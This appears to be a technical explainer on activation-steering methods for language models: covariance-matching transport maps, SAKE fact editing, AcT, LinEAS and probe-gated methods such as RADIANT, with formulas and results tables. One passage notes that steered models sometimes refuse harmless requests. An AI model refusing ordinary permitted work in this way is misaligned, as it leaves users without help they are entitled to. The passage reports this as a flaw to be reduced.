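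The table also weakens the case for matching the covariance in this task. Shifting the mean of all vectors gives about the same toxicity as matching the covariance on only the selected ones (0.28 against 0.29), with slightly less fluent continuations and slightly better predictions on Wikipedia. So applying a steering vector more often might achieve at least part of what the covariance map does.

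### Editing facts with the same map

The strongest evidence for matching the covariance comes from a different problem, knowledge editing, which aims to change a single fact in a model, such as who is president of the United States, without affecting anything else. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) treats the fact as a distribution over many prompts rather than as one sentence. For each fact, a language model wrote about 100 paraphrases of the prompt and, in some experiments, prompts about the fact's logical implications, such as who the president's son is.

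SAKE gets its source activations by running the paraphrases through the model unchanged, which leads to the old answer. It gets its target activations by running them again after an instruction that makes the model give the new answer. It takes the last hidden vector at the last token of each prompt and fits the same map that Singh and colleagues use. For a new prompt, it applies the map only if the prompt's embedding lies within a fixed distance of the centre of the paraphrases. Otherwise the model runs unedited, so deleting an edit's map removes the edit.

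Scialanga and colleagues tested 2,000 edits from Counterfact, a standard collection of false facts to insert, on GPT2-XL and Llama 2-7b. Accuracy is how often the model gives the new answer to the original prompt, and generality is how often it does so for paraphrases. "Uniform steering" uses the same procedure but shifts only the mean, and ROME edits the model's weights.

| | GPT2-XL accuracy | GPT2-XL generality | Llama 2 accuracy | Llama 2 generality |
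|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform steering | 85.1% | 35.5% | 91.1% | 40.7% |
| SAKE | 97.0% | 84.9% | 97.7% | 82.0% |
| ROME | 99.6% | 73.7% | 100.0% | 68.2% |

Adding the covariance more than doubled generality in both models, a far larger effect than in the toxicity experiments. A likely reason is that the target distribution is narrow here, because all the target activations lead to the same next word, while the source activations vary with the wording of the paraphrase. A constant shift preserves that variation, so many paraphrases end up outside the region where the model gives the new answer. Matching the covariance reduces the variation and brings them into that region. The edit also has to determine only the next few words, whereas a detoxified model has to produce sensible text for longer.

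The benefit was less consistent for logical implications. On one type of two-step question in the Popular dataset, GPT2-XL answered 50.0% correctly with SAKE and 47.9% with the mean shift. The difference was much larger for Llama 2, at 44.3% against 20.8%. Scialanga and colleagues also tested whether an edit lasted when they followed it with a prompt that cast doubt on it. With SAKE, GPT2-XL kept the new answer in 98.7% of 150 cases, compared with 33.3% or less for ROME and 4.0% or less for stating the new fact in the prompt.

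On Llama 2, SAKE was worse than ROME at leaving unrelated facts unchanged (85.6% against 93.5%). It was slightly worse than a steering vector computed from a pair of prompts at preserving other facts about the same subject (56.9% against 59.4%). These scores depend mostly on the rule for when to apply the map. A stricter distance threshold leaves more unrelated prompts unchanged but misses more paraphrases.

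SAKE also fits its matrices on little data. Llama 2-7b has 4,096 coordinates, and a hundred paraphrases show no variance in nearly all directions. Scialanga and colleagues therefore use a regularisation setting in their optimal transport software, 0.01 for GPT2-XL and 0.5 for Llama 2, which adds the same small variance in every direction to both covariances. In directions where neither sample varies, the two regularised variances are equal, so the map leaves the spread of the activations unchanged. What they call a full covariance map therefore reshapes at most a few hundred dimensions.

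## Mapping each neuron separately

Matching the covariance requires a full matrix at every place we edit. Gemma2-2B has 2,304 coordinates at each of these places, so each matrix has 5.3 million entries. Rodríguez and colleagues edited the outputs of 52 normalisation layers in this model. Storing a matrix for each layer would take 276 million numbers, more than a tenth of the model's parameter count. Their method, AcT, needs only two numbers per coordinate, which take up less than a megabyte for all 52 layers.

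Two numbers per neuron are also much easier to estimate. A few hundred texts are enough to fit a line to the values of a single coordinate, but they leave most directions of the activation space with no estimated width. Accuracy matters more when a method edits many layers, because each edit changes the activations that reach the next edited layer and errors can build up.

AcT treats the values of each coordinate, often called a neuron, as a separate one-dimensional distribution. It moves each neuron's source values onto its target values independently of the other neurons.

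### The cost of ignoring correlations

Matching each coordinate separately can miss the target's shape. In the earlier example, the source is an upright ellipse (variances 1 and 4) and the target is a thin, slanted one (variances 8 and 5). Multiplying the first coordinate by $\sqrt 8 \approx 2.8$ and the second by $\sqrt{5/4} \approx 1.1$, then shifting the means, gives each coordinate the right mean and variance. But the two coordinates are still uncorrelated, so the moved cloud is a broad, upright ellipse.

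The point $(1,-2)$ ends up at about $(5.8,-1.2)$. If the target is Gaussian, fewer than one in a hundred million of its points are that far out. The plain mean shift sent the same point to $(4,-1)$, and one in two thousand of the Gaussian's points are that far out. So rescaling each coordinate correctly can leave a point further from the target than not rescaling.

Mapping each neuron separately loses nothing if the source and target have the same correlations between neurons. The full covariance map is then diagonal, so it is the same as the separate maps taken together. The correlations might be roughly the same for toxic and harmless comments, since both are mostly ordinary English. Rodríguez and colleagues compared the standard deviations of single neurons, which don't show whether the correlations match.

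### The exact map in one dimension

In one dimension, optimal transport has a simple solution, which is to match percentiles. If a neuron's value is higher than in 80% of toxic texts, the map replaces it with the value that is higher than in 80% of harmless texts. In symbols,

$$T(a) = Q_{\text{target}}\big(F_{\text{source}}(a)\big),$$

where $F_{\text{source}}(a)$, the cumulative distribution function, is the share of source values at or below $a$, and the quantile function $Q_{\text{target}}$ turns a share back into a target value.

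To see why this is the cheapest map, take two source values $a_1<a_2$ and two target values $b_1<b_2$. We can pair them in order, or we can cross them and send $a_1$ to $b_2$ and $a_2$ to $b_1$. The crossed pairing has the higher total squared distance, by

$$2\,(a_2-a_1)(b_2-b_1) > 0.$$

If a map reverses the order of two values, restoring their order always improves it, so the optimal map keeps all the values in order. For two samples of equal size, we can find this map by sorting both and pairing the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.

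A toxic comment may have the lowest value for one neuron and the highest for another, so its partner in these pairs can change from neuron to neuron. The method works without paired data because the texts in a pair don't need to correspond to each other.

Rodríguez and colleagues fit a straight line through the sorted pairs instead of using the exact map. They considered the exact map to need too much computation to estimate and too much memory to store, because each of the roughly 120,000 neurons in the 52 layers would need its own pair of functions. With only a few hundred texts, the exact map would also fit the noise in the sample.

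### Fitting the line

Let $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$ be the $i$-th smallest source and target values of a neuron, and $m_a$ and $m_b$ the two means. The map is $T(a)=\omega a+\beta$, and ordinary least squares gives

$$\omega=\frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-m_a)(b_{(i)}-m_b)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-m_a)^2},\qquad \beta=m_b-\omega\, m_a .$$

They call this Linear-AcT. Mean-AcT is the simpler version with $\omega=1$, which only shifts the mean.

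For example, suppose a neuron has the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on four source texts and 1, 4, 5 and 10 on four target texts. The means are 1.5 and 5. The sum of products in the numerator is $6+0.5+0+7.5=14$, and the source's sum of squares is 5, so the slope is 2.8 and the intercept is $5-2.8\times1.5=0.8$. (The preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues divides by the target's sum of squares, which would give a slope of one third and squeeze the source when it needs stretching. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 has the correct formula.)

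| Source value | Paired target value | Mean shift (+3.5) | Fitted line | Gaussian map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.55 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 6.45 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 9.35 |
| Mean squared error | | 4.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The last column uses the one-dimensional Gaussian transport map. Its slope is the ratio of the two standard deviations, here about 2.90, which gives the moved values exactly the target's variance. Linear-AcT's least-squares slope is this ratio multiplied by the correlation between the two sorted samples (0.966 in the example), so it is never larger. Linear-AcT therefore leaves the moved values slightly too narrowly spread unless the two distributions have the same shape. But it gets as close to the target in Wasserstein distance as a line can. A line with a positive slope keeps the values in order, so the error in the table,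 which least squares minimizes, is the squared Wasserstein distance.

A linear map can't turn a distribution with one peak into one with two. Rodríguez and colleagues found that most neurons' activations have a single peak, and left the other cases to future work.

### Limiting the range

The fit is least reliable at the extremes, where there are few source values, and a slope above 1 pushes extreme values further out. When suppressing something, such as toxicity, AcT therefore edits only values within the range of the source values used for fitting, but it edits every value when adding a concept.

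In the example, the limit leaves any value below 0 or above 3 unchanged. This creates a jump, since 3 becomes 9.2 while 3.1 stays at 3.1. Rodríguez and colleagues tried ranges from the middle fifth of the source values up to no limit. With Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B, the full observed range reduced toxicity the most among those that didn't raise perplexity on Wikipedia by more than one point. Removing the limit raised perplexity further.

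The limit probably leaves more values unedited than one would expect from the fitting data, because the range comes from averages over tokens, and values at single tokens vary more than those averages.

### Setting the strength

At strength $\lambda$, AcT moves a value by a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from $a$ to $T(a)$. If $T$ is an optimal transport map, the clouds at intermediate strengths form the shortest path between source and target, an idea from Robert McCann's 1997 work. In the example, a strength of 0.5 moves the value 3 to 6.1, halfway to 9.2.

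Rodríguez and colleagues contrast this with the unlimited strengths of earlier steering vectors. The contrast holds for vectors whose length is arbitrary, such as one taken from a classifier. But Mean-AcT changes $a$ to $a+\lambda(m_b-m_a)$, which is exactly what the earlier methods produce when the vector is a difference of means. In both cases, a strength of 1 makes the means coincide.

If the strength is fixed and there is no range limit, the edit can become part of the model. A linear layer that outputs $\gamma a+\delta$, followed by the edit, is equivalent to a linear layer with different constants, so the edited model runs as fast as the original. With the range limit, the edit must remain a separate step, because a linear layer can't treat values inside and outside a range differently. AcT then adds only a comparison, a multiplication and an addition per neuron, a tiny part of the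 model's computation.

### Fitting one layer after another

AcT fits its maps one layer at a time, as Belrose and colleagues did with LEACE, instead of fitting them all at once on the unedited model. It fits the first map, runs the texts through the model with that map switched on, fits the second map to the resulting activations, and continues to the last layer. In Rodríguez and colleagues' procedure, the target texts also pass through the edits. If the first map is a plain shift, the source and target activations move by the same vector, so AcT fits the second map to a target that has moved away from where the activations of harmless text normally lie.

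Sequential fitting reduced toxicity only slightly more than simultaneous fitting. With Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B's normalisation layers, 0.56% of continuations were toxic with sequential fitting and 0.65% with simultaneous fitting. For Llama3-8B's attention outputs, the figures were 1.35% and 1.38%. The toxicity classifier rated fewer continuations toxic with sequential fitting in all six comparisons, but the differences were mostly smaller than the variation between runs. Sequential fitting also raised perplexity on Wikipedia slightly each time, so it may just be a somewhat stronger edit.

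### Earlier methods as affine maps

Rodríguez and colleagues show that many earlier steering methods also apply a slope and an intercept to each neuron. ActAdd, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, and CAA, by Nina Panickssery and colleagues, add a steering vector to the activations, so their slope is 1. The slope is also 1 in the method of Kenneth Li and colleagues, which adds vectors to attention heads. These vectors come from either a difference of means (ITI-M) or a linear classifier (ITI-C).

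Xavier Suau and colleagues proposed two methods that change the slope. Det-zero, from 2022, fixes selected neurons at a constant. AurA, from 2024, dampens each neuron according to how well its value identifies toxic text. It silences a neuron that separates toxic from harmless text perfectly and doesn't change one that does no better than chance. The other two methods in the comparison are RepE, by Andy Zou and colleagues, which computes a new vector for each input from a pair of prompts, and EAST, which Nate Rahn and colleagues developed for language-model agents.

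| Method | Slope | Intercept | Value taken from each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Det-zero | 0 | Target mean | Maximum over tokens |
| AurA | 1 or less | 0 | Maximum over tokens |
| ActAdd | 1 | Difference between two prompts | Last token |
| RepE | 1 | Difference between two prompts, new for each input | Last token |
| CAA, ITI-M | 1 | Difference of means | Last token |
| EAST | 1 | Roughly the target mean | Last token |
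| ITI-C | 1 | From a linear classifier | Last token |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | Difference of means | Average over tokens |
| Linear-AcT | Fitted | Fitted | Average over tokens |

The table makes the methods easy to compare and shows that hardly any of them adjust the spread of a neuron's values. It doesn't show that the earlier methods are forms of optimal transport, because any function that multiplies by one number and adds another fits the format, however its author chose the numbers. Shifting by the difference of means is the transport map when the two distributions have the same shape, but AurA's slope doesn't depend on a target distribution. The format also leaves out maps that mix neurons, such as LEACE and the full covariance map.

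### Toxicity results

For the toxicity tests, Rodríguez and colleagues tried each method on several types of layer and at several strengths. They reported the setting with the lowest toxicity among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by less than one point. The results for Gemma2-2B were:

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity of continuations | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
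| No edit | 4.17% | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1% |
| ActAdd | 3.96% | 14.69 | 6.67 | 53.0% |
| AurA | 2.12% | 14.18 | 7.04 | 53.0% |
| ITI-C | 0.74% | 14.90 | 7.44 | 52.6% |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 7.99 | 51.3% |

Both versions of AcT removed nearly all the toxicity the classifier could detect, and lowered MMLU scores by between one and two points. Rescaling the neurons did not help here, and Mean-AcT did slightly less damage on all three other measures.

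On Llama3-8B, Linear-AcT reduced the share of toxic continuations from 5.80% to 1.35%, Mean-AcT reduced it to 1.38%, and ITI-C to 1.60%. Each method lowered the MMLU score by less than one point. When a chat model judged the same continuations, Mean-AcT did better than Linear-AcT, with 5.6% classed as toxic compared with 6.7%.

AcT's main practical advantage was that it needed less tuning. It did best at a strength of 1 in nearly every setting, whereas the best strength for ITI-C ranged from 1 to 13 depending on the layer. On Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT left between 0.56% and 1.30% of continuations toxic across three types of layer, while ITI-C left between 0.74% and 4.50%. The exception was Llama3-8B's feed-forward layers, where both versions of AcT left more than 2% of continuations toxic and lowered MMLU scores by over three points, even at strengths below 1.

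Linear-AcT did produce slightly more varied text than Mean-AcT and ITI-C. Self-BLEU measures how much the sentences in a set repeat one another, with a score of 1 for identical sentences. The unedited model scored 0.130, Linear-AcT 0.134, Mean-AcT 0.140 and ITI-C 0.144. All four scores are close, but they fit the idea that a map which also matches the spread of activations keeps more of the text's normal variation.

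### Truthfulness results

The fitted slope helped a little on TruthfulQA:

| Method | Gemma2-2B MC1 | Gemma2-2B MC2 | Llama3-8B MC1 | Llama3-8B MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.1% | 32.8% | 25.5% | 40.3% |
| ActAdd | 23.0% | 34.8% | 26.2% | 40.9% |
| ITI-C | 24.5% | 37.1% | 30.1% | 45.4% |
| Mean-AcT | 25.1% | 38.7% | 32.9% | 48.2% |
| Linear-AcT | 26.0% | 40.2% | 33.2% | 48.7% |

Linear-AcT lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.6 points on Gemma2-2B and 0.6 points on Llama3-8B. Rodríguez and colleagues limited the strength of the other methods so that accuracy fell by no more than about the same amount. This limit matters for ITI-C, which more than halved MMLU accuracy when applied to some layers at high strengths.

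These scores depended heavily on which layers AcT edited. It achieved them by editing the outputs of all the normalisation layers. When Linear-AcT edited only Gemma2-2B's attention outputs or only its feed-forward outputs, it raised MC1 by less than one point, and ITI-C did better in both cases.

### Adding a concept

Steering can also make a model write about a chosen topic. For each of seven concepts, including football, clouds and flowers, Rodríguez and colleagues used 700 sentences about the concept as the target and 700 about other things as the source. Gemma2-2B then continued the phrase "Once upon a time" 500 times at each steering strength, and a chat model judged whether each continuation was about the concept.

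The football examples change gradually as the strength increases. At a strength of 0, the story is about an old man who gathers mushrooms in a forest. At 0.5, it's about a woman who plays soccer with her friends on Saturdays, and at 1, the text is a short history of watching football on television.

Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, where the median share of continuations about the concept was 87% and their perplexity was 8.5. At higher strengths, the concept appeared less often and perplexity rose quickly. Mean-AcT peaked at about 2.5, and ITI-C needed a strength of about 5 to match Linear-AcT. Rodríguez and colleagues take Linear-AcT's peak at 1 as support for the theory, and Mean-AcT's later peak as a sign that it approximates the transport map less well.

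A method that peaks at a strength of 1 is better for users who don't want to search for the right strength, but the theory doesn't determine where the peak should be. Full transport makes the activations resemble those of sentences about football, and a stronger push could still make the model write more about football. The formula may be part of the explanation. At strength $\lambda$, the slope of Linear-AcT is $1+\lambda(\omega-1)$. If the fitted slope $\omega$ is 0.5, a strength of 2 maps every value of the neuron to the same number, and higher strengths reverse the order of the values. Mean-AcT keeps a slope of 1 at any strength, so we expect it to tolerate stronger edits.

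AcT also works on image generators. In Stable Diffusion XL, it raised the share of images in a chosen style from about 12% to 95%, while the images kept roughly 80% of their similarity to the original prompt.

### Training all the maps together

AcT fits each map to its own layer as well as possible, even if this makes later layers harder to fit. With sequential fitting, a later map can correct the resulting error, but the earlier map that caused it stays the same.

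LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering), which the same group at Apple introduced in 2025, trains all the maps at the same time. As in Linear-AcT, each neuron's map has one slope and one intercept, and only the way of choosing these numbers is different. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the group's paper, describes the method and the tests below.

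LinEAS minimises the total mismatch over all edited layers:

$$\mathcal C=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u^{(i)}_{\ell j}-v^{(i)}_{\ell j}\big)^2 .$$

Here $u^{(i)}_{\ell j}$ is the $i$-th smallest value of neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$ when the source texts run through the edited model, and $v^{(i)}_{\ell j}$ is the $i$-th smallest value when the target texts run through the unedited model. The target values therefore stay fixed as the maps change, unlike in AcT's sequential procedure. The inner average is the squared Wasserstein distance for one neuron. In the four-text example, it is 17 before any edit, 4.75 after the mean shift and 0.70 after the fitted line.

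The loss still compares neurons one at a time, so it doesn't directly measure correlations within a layer. It may reflect some of them indirectly, because the next layer adds the neurons' activations together, and the spread of a sum depends on how its terms are correlated. A wrong correlation in one layer can therefore produce a wrong spread in the next.

### One training step

Each training step runs a batch of source texts through the model with the current maps applied. At every edited layer, the program sorts each neuron's values, compares them with the sorted target values, and adds the result to the loss. The target activations never change, so the program can compute them once and store them.

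Backpropagation then computes how a small change in each slope and intercept would affect the total loss. The calculation passes backwards through the model's layers, but their weights stay frozen. The adjustment to a neuron's slope in layer 3 therefore depends on the mismatch in layer 3 and in every edited layer after it. The program adjusts all the slopes and intercepts to reduce the loss, then starts the next step.

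There is also an optional penalty for editing too many neurons:

$$\gamma\sum_\ell\Big[c_1\big(\lVert\omega_\ell-1\rVert_1+\lVert\beta_\ell\rVert_1\big)+c_G\sqrt{d_\ell}\,\big(\lVert\omega_\ell-1\rVert_2+\lVert\beta_\ell\rVert_2\big)\Big].$$

The penalty measures how far the slopes are from 1 and the intercepts are from 0, the values that leave a neuron unedited. The first part adds up the absolute values of these differences and leaves some individual neurons unedited. The second part uses the length of the vector of differences for all the slopes or all the intercepts in a layer of $d_\ell$ neurons, and can leave the whole layer unedited. The number $\gamma$ sets the penalty's weight.

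The program applies the penalty after each update. For the first part, it moves every slope towards 1 and every intercept towards 0 by a fixed amount, stopping at those values. If the amount is 0.01, a slope of 1.25 becomes 1.24, while a slope of 1.006 becomes exactly 1. The edit therefore leaves a neuron unchanged if changing it would do little to reduce the mismatch.

### Tests with 32 texts

Rodríguez and colleagues fitted every method on only 32 toxic and 32 harmless comments, and trained LinEAS for 1,000 steps without the sparsity penalty. They tested it on 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and on TET, a set of 2,546 prompts designed to elicit toxic answers.

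One baseline used reinforcement learning to train a small add-on to the model's weights, with a reward from the same classifier that later scored the test. This gave it an advantage over the steering methods, which had no access to that classifier. Each cell below shows the toxic share on RealToxicityPrompts, then on TET.

| Method | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
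| No edit | 3.0% / 23.1% | 4.0% / 13.4% | 4.3% / 18.6% | 3.9% / 25.2% |
| ITI-C | 1.9% / 18.2% | 1.2% / 7.2% | 2.8% / 15.2% | 3.0% / 20.7% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.5% / 13.9% | 1.6% / 7.8% | 2.2% / 11.1% | 2.3% / 16.0% |
| LinEAS | 1.1% / 12.7% | 0.7% / 4.0% | 2.3% / 12.1% | 1.9% / 15.4% |
| Trained on the scorer | 1.1% / 7.9% | 0.8% / 3.5% | 2.0% / 5.1% | 1.3% / 6.6% |

LinEAS did better than Linear-AcT on three of the four models, though the gain was large only on Gemma2-2B. It raised perplexity on Wikipedia by less than 0.7 and lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one point. Rodríguez and colleagues describe it as often on par with the baseline trained on the scorer, which is true of the two smaller models on RealToxicityPrompts. On the harder TET prompts, the baseline was ahead on every model, and on the two 7B models it left fewer than half as many toxic answers as LinEAS did.

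The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training either, because each method edited the type of layer that suited it best (normalisation layers for LinEAS and attention outputs for Linear-AcT). Rodríguez and colleagues do report that LinEAS depends much less on the choice of layer than Linear-AcT or ITI-C does.

The other baselines did worse. Telling the model to continue "in a non-toxic way" increased toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts for three of the four models, but reduced it slightly on TET. ReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations by gradient descent, usually reduced toxicity less than LinEAS and did more damage, cutting DeepSeek-7B's MMLU accuracy from 48% to 36%.

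CAA, the difference-of-means vector, had little effect when applied to a single middle layer. When applied to every layer, it reduced the share of toxic continuations from DeepSeek-7B to 0.07%, but perplexity on Wikipedia exceeded 1,000 and MMLU accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the low toxicity score isn't evidence of successful steering. The model probably broke down because CAA adds a full difference of means to the running sum at every layer, so the shifts accumulate. Mean-AcT also shifts means in many layers, but its best results came from editing what each block adds to the sum, which shifts each contribution only once.

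Training the maps together takes longer. Fitting took 4 seconds for ITI-C, 16 seconds for Linear-AcT, a little over 9 minutes for LinEAS, and 99 minutes for the baseline trained on the scorer.

### Editing one neuron in a hundred

Rodríguez and colleagues then added the sparsity penalty and gradually increased it, using Qwen-7B and the same 32 texts per side. LinEAS could leave about 99% of the neurons unchanged and still reduce toxicity about as much as without the penalty. As it edited fewer neurons, perplexity on Wikipedia fell and MMLU accuracy rose.

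So most of the edits in the full version weren't needed, and some did harm. With only 32 texts in each set, many neurons will differ between the sets by chance, and a method without a penalty will correct those differences too. Training for too long had a similar effect. After 100 steps the edit was too weak, but after 10,000 the model's general performance had declined, which Rodríguez and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

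The part of the penalty that acts on whole layers also selected similar layers for different concepts. In Gemma2-2B, maps for day, night, elephants, football and fishing concentrated their edits in the same few layers. Some forms of the penalty favoured layers 14 to 16, while others favoured 5, 8 and 9.

### Combining two maps

If one map adds elephants and another adds football, applying both in turn at every layer should ideally produce a story with both. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this with the five concepts above. They fitted each map on 50 sentences about its concept and 50 generic sentences, all written by a larger Gemma model. Gemma2-2B then wrote 200 stories for each pair of maps, and a chat model checked them for the concepts.

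| | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present, one map | 82% | 73% |
| One of the two concepts present, both maps | 17% | 52% |
| Both concepts in the same story, both maps | 1.3% | 19% |

The 73% is for LinEAS without the penalty, and the 19% is for the version with both parts of the penalty. Linear-AcT was better at adding a single concept, but combining two of its maps almost always failed, and even a single concept usually disappeared.

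The order of the maps matters, and the formula suggests why they interfere. Applying the second map after the first gives

$$T_2(T_1(a))=\omega_2\omega_1 a+\omega_2\beta_1+\beta_2,$$

so the second map multiplies the first map's shift by its own slope. Each map also assumes that its input comes from generic text, which is no longer true once the other map has moved it. Two maps that edit different neurons avoid the first problem, and this was part of the reason for trying sparse maps. But sparsity explains little of the difference, since LinEAS without any penalty already produced both concepts in 16% of stories. Most of the gain must come from the way LinEAS chooses the slopes and intercepts, and the experiment doesn't show which part of that is responsible.

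Asking for both concepts in the prompt worked about as well, with both appearing in 17% of stories. Prompting a 2-billion-parameter model is a fairly weak baseline, and both approaches got the two concepts together in less than a fifth of the stories.

LinEAS's training also doesn't penalize changes to harmless text, because only source texts pass through the maps. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) added a learned strength that can vary with the input, and found that training on LinEAS's loss alone pushed the strength close to 1 for every activation.

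## Editing only flagged activations

A steering map fitted to undesirable text can damage text that needed no change. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* shows this in an example that uses bananas in place of toxicity. The researchers computed a steering vector that moves sentences about bananas towards refusals, and added it to every activation. The unedited model continued "Once upon a time" with an old man who lived in a forest, but the edited model continued it with a programming remark about creating an instance of a "User" class. The edited model also still wrote about bananas when given a story about a monkey that eats them.

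Such damage is one reason steered models sometimes refuse harmless requests. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) lists conditional steering, which edits activations for only some inputs, as one remedy. In Singh and colleagues' earlier toxicity experiments, the covariance map did far more harm on Wikipedia text when it edited every vector than when it edited only some. But conditional steering needs a rule for deciding which activations to edit.

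### Three rules for when to edit

The simplest rule, which Singh and colleagues used for toxicity, is to edit an activation if it lies closer to the source mean than to the target mean. Squaring both distances and cancelling terms gives

$$\lVert h-\mu_P\rVert<\lVert h-\mu_Q\rVert \iff (\mu_Q-\mu_P)^\top\Big(h-\frac{\mu_P+\mu_Q}{2}\Big)<0 .$$

So the rule is a linear probe that needs no training. Its boundary is a flat surface halfway between the two means, whatever the shapes of the clouds. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with means $(0,0)$ and $(3,1)$, it edits every point with $3x+y<5$. If both clouds are Gaussian, it edits 92% of the source but also 32% of the target, because the target cloud is wide enough to extend well past the boundary.

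Training a probe on labelled examples can give a better direction and threshold, and can account for one kind of mistake being worse than the other. However, a probe that does well on its training texts may do less well during generation. This could be why classifiers did worse than the nearest-mean rule in Singh and colleagues' toxicity tests. The classifiers probably learned from complete comments, while a model generating text mostly produces activations for unfinished ones.

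Both rules give a yes-or-no answer, so they treat nearly identical activations differently. In the example, the nearest-mean rule edits $(1.6,\,0.1)$ but not $(1.7,\,0)$. A mean shift would send the first point to $(4.6,\,1.1)$ and leave the second where it is. A continuous strength avoids this jump:

$$h \;\mapsto\; \big(1-g(h)\big)\,h+g(h)\,T(h),$$

where $g(h)$ lies between 0 and 1. If $g$ is the probability that a probe assigns to the source class, two points near the boundary both move about halfway.

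The strength of an edit can also be set without a probe. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) moves each activation by its distance to the nearer of two class means, one for requests the model accepts and one for requests it refuses. This is meant to keep the edited activation in a region that the training data cover. It limits the size of the edit but doesn't test which class the activation belongs to.

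A linear probe becomes more confident the farther an activation lies from its boundary, even where it had no training data. A probe trained on toxic and harmless comments might therefore give a confident but meaningless answer for a page of computer code. To address this, Dalili and colleagues add a second check, which compares a prompt's distance from the fitting data with the distances of a set of reference prompts. They steer at full strength when the distance is within the usual range, more weakly beyond it, and not at all when the prompt is farther out than every reference prompt.

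### ITI, which edits everything

The most detailed study of using a trained probe to decide which activations to edit concerns truthfulness, and its baseline is inference-time intervention (ITI). In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) combined the 817 questions in TruthfulQA with answers to make 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. They trained a linear probe on every attention head of LLaMA-7B, using the head's activation at the last token of each pair. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly.

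ITI takes the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes and adds $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to each one's activation at every generated token. The direction $\theta$ comes from the probe or from the difference of means, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation along it. ITI doesn't use the probes to decide when to edit, so each head gets the same shift whether the model is about to write something true or something false. Li and colleagues had no theory for the best $K$ or $\alpha$, so they found them by trial and error.

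Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proposed a more selective method, RADIANT, in *Risk-Aware Distributional Intervention Policies for Language Models* (later retitled *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations*). They also object that ITI edits heads in several layers, because an edit in an early layer changes the activations that reach later layers, and the probes and shifts for those layers no longer fit. RADIANT edits heads in only one layer.

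### RADIANT's probes and vote

RADIANT trains a linear probe on each head's activation $a$. The probe computes a score $\vartheta+\theta^\top a$ and turns it into a probability $p$ that the text is undesirable. It classifies the text as undesirable when the score is at least 0, which is when $p$ is at least one half.

Two error rates matter here. The false-positive rate is the share of desirable texts that the probe flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of undesirable texts that it misses. Neither is suitable for training by gradient descent, because a rate changes only when a text crosses the boundary and is flat everywhere else. Nguyen and colleagues replace the counts with probabilities:

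$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0}p_i,\qquad \mathrm{FNR}=\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}(1-p_i).$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 for an undesirable text, and $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable texts. Training minimises $\mathrm{FPR}+w\,\mathrm{FNR}$, where a weight $w$ above 1 penalises missed texts more than false alarms. One text can add at most $1/N_0$ or $w/N_1$ to this loss. Under the log loss of ordinary logistic regression, a single confident mistake can add an arbitrarily large amount, so outliers influence the boundary more.

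The weight has a side effect on weak heads. Suppose a head's activations carry no information about truth, so that its probe flags the same share $q$ of both classes. Its loss is $q+w(1-q)$, which for any $w$ above 1 is lowest when $q=1$. A probe that can't tell the classes apart therefore learns to flag everything. Nguyen and colleagues' own sweep on Llama-7B shows how far this goes:

| Weight $w$ | Desirable texts flagged | Undesirable texts missed | True\*Info |
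|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 32% | 32% | 24.4% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 11% | 29.1% |
| 2.0 | 76% | 5% | 34.8% |
| 2.5 | 78% | 0% | 40.4% |
| 3.0 | 97% | 0% | 34.2% |

The two error rates are averages over all probes. At a weight of 2.5, the value used for the main results, the probes flag an average of 78% of truthful answers, so RADIANT is much less selective than its design suggests.

A layer then flags a text if at least $\tau$ of its heads do. Nguyen and colleagues choose $\tau$ to miss as few undesirable texts as possible, and use false positives only to break ties. They edit the layer that does best on these criteria, which for Llama-7B lies between layers 11 and 14. Their plots for this model use a threshold of 11 out of 32 heads. If the chosen layer is typical, about 25 heads would flag an average truthful answer, so the method would rarely leave one unedited. When the layer flags a text, RADIANT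 edits only the heads whose own probes flagged it.

### The smallest edit that satisfies the probe

Singh and colleagues estimate the target distribution for their covariance map from desirable text. RADIANT instead searches for the nearest distribution that the probe would not flag.

Let $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the activations that one head's probe flags. RADIANT treats this distribution as Gaussian and looks for a new Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ that minimises

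$$\lVert\mu-\hat\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\Sigma^{1/2}-\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the second term adds up the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. The sum equals the squared Wasserstein distance if the two clouds have the same axes, and is otherwise somewhat larger. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the second term is 6.36, while the covariances contribute 6 to the squared Wasserstein distance.

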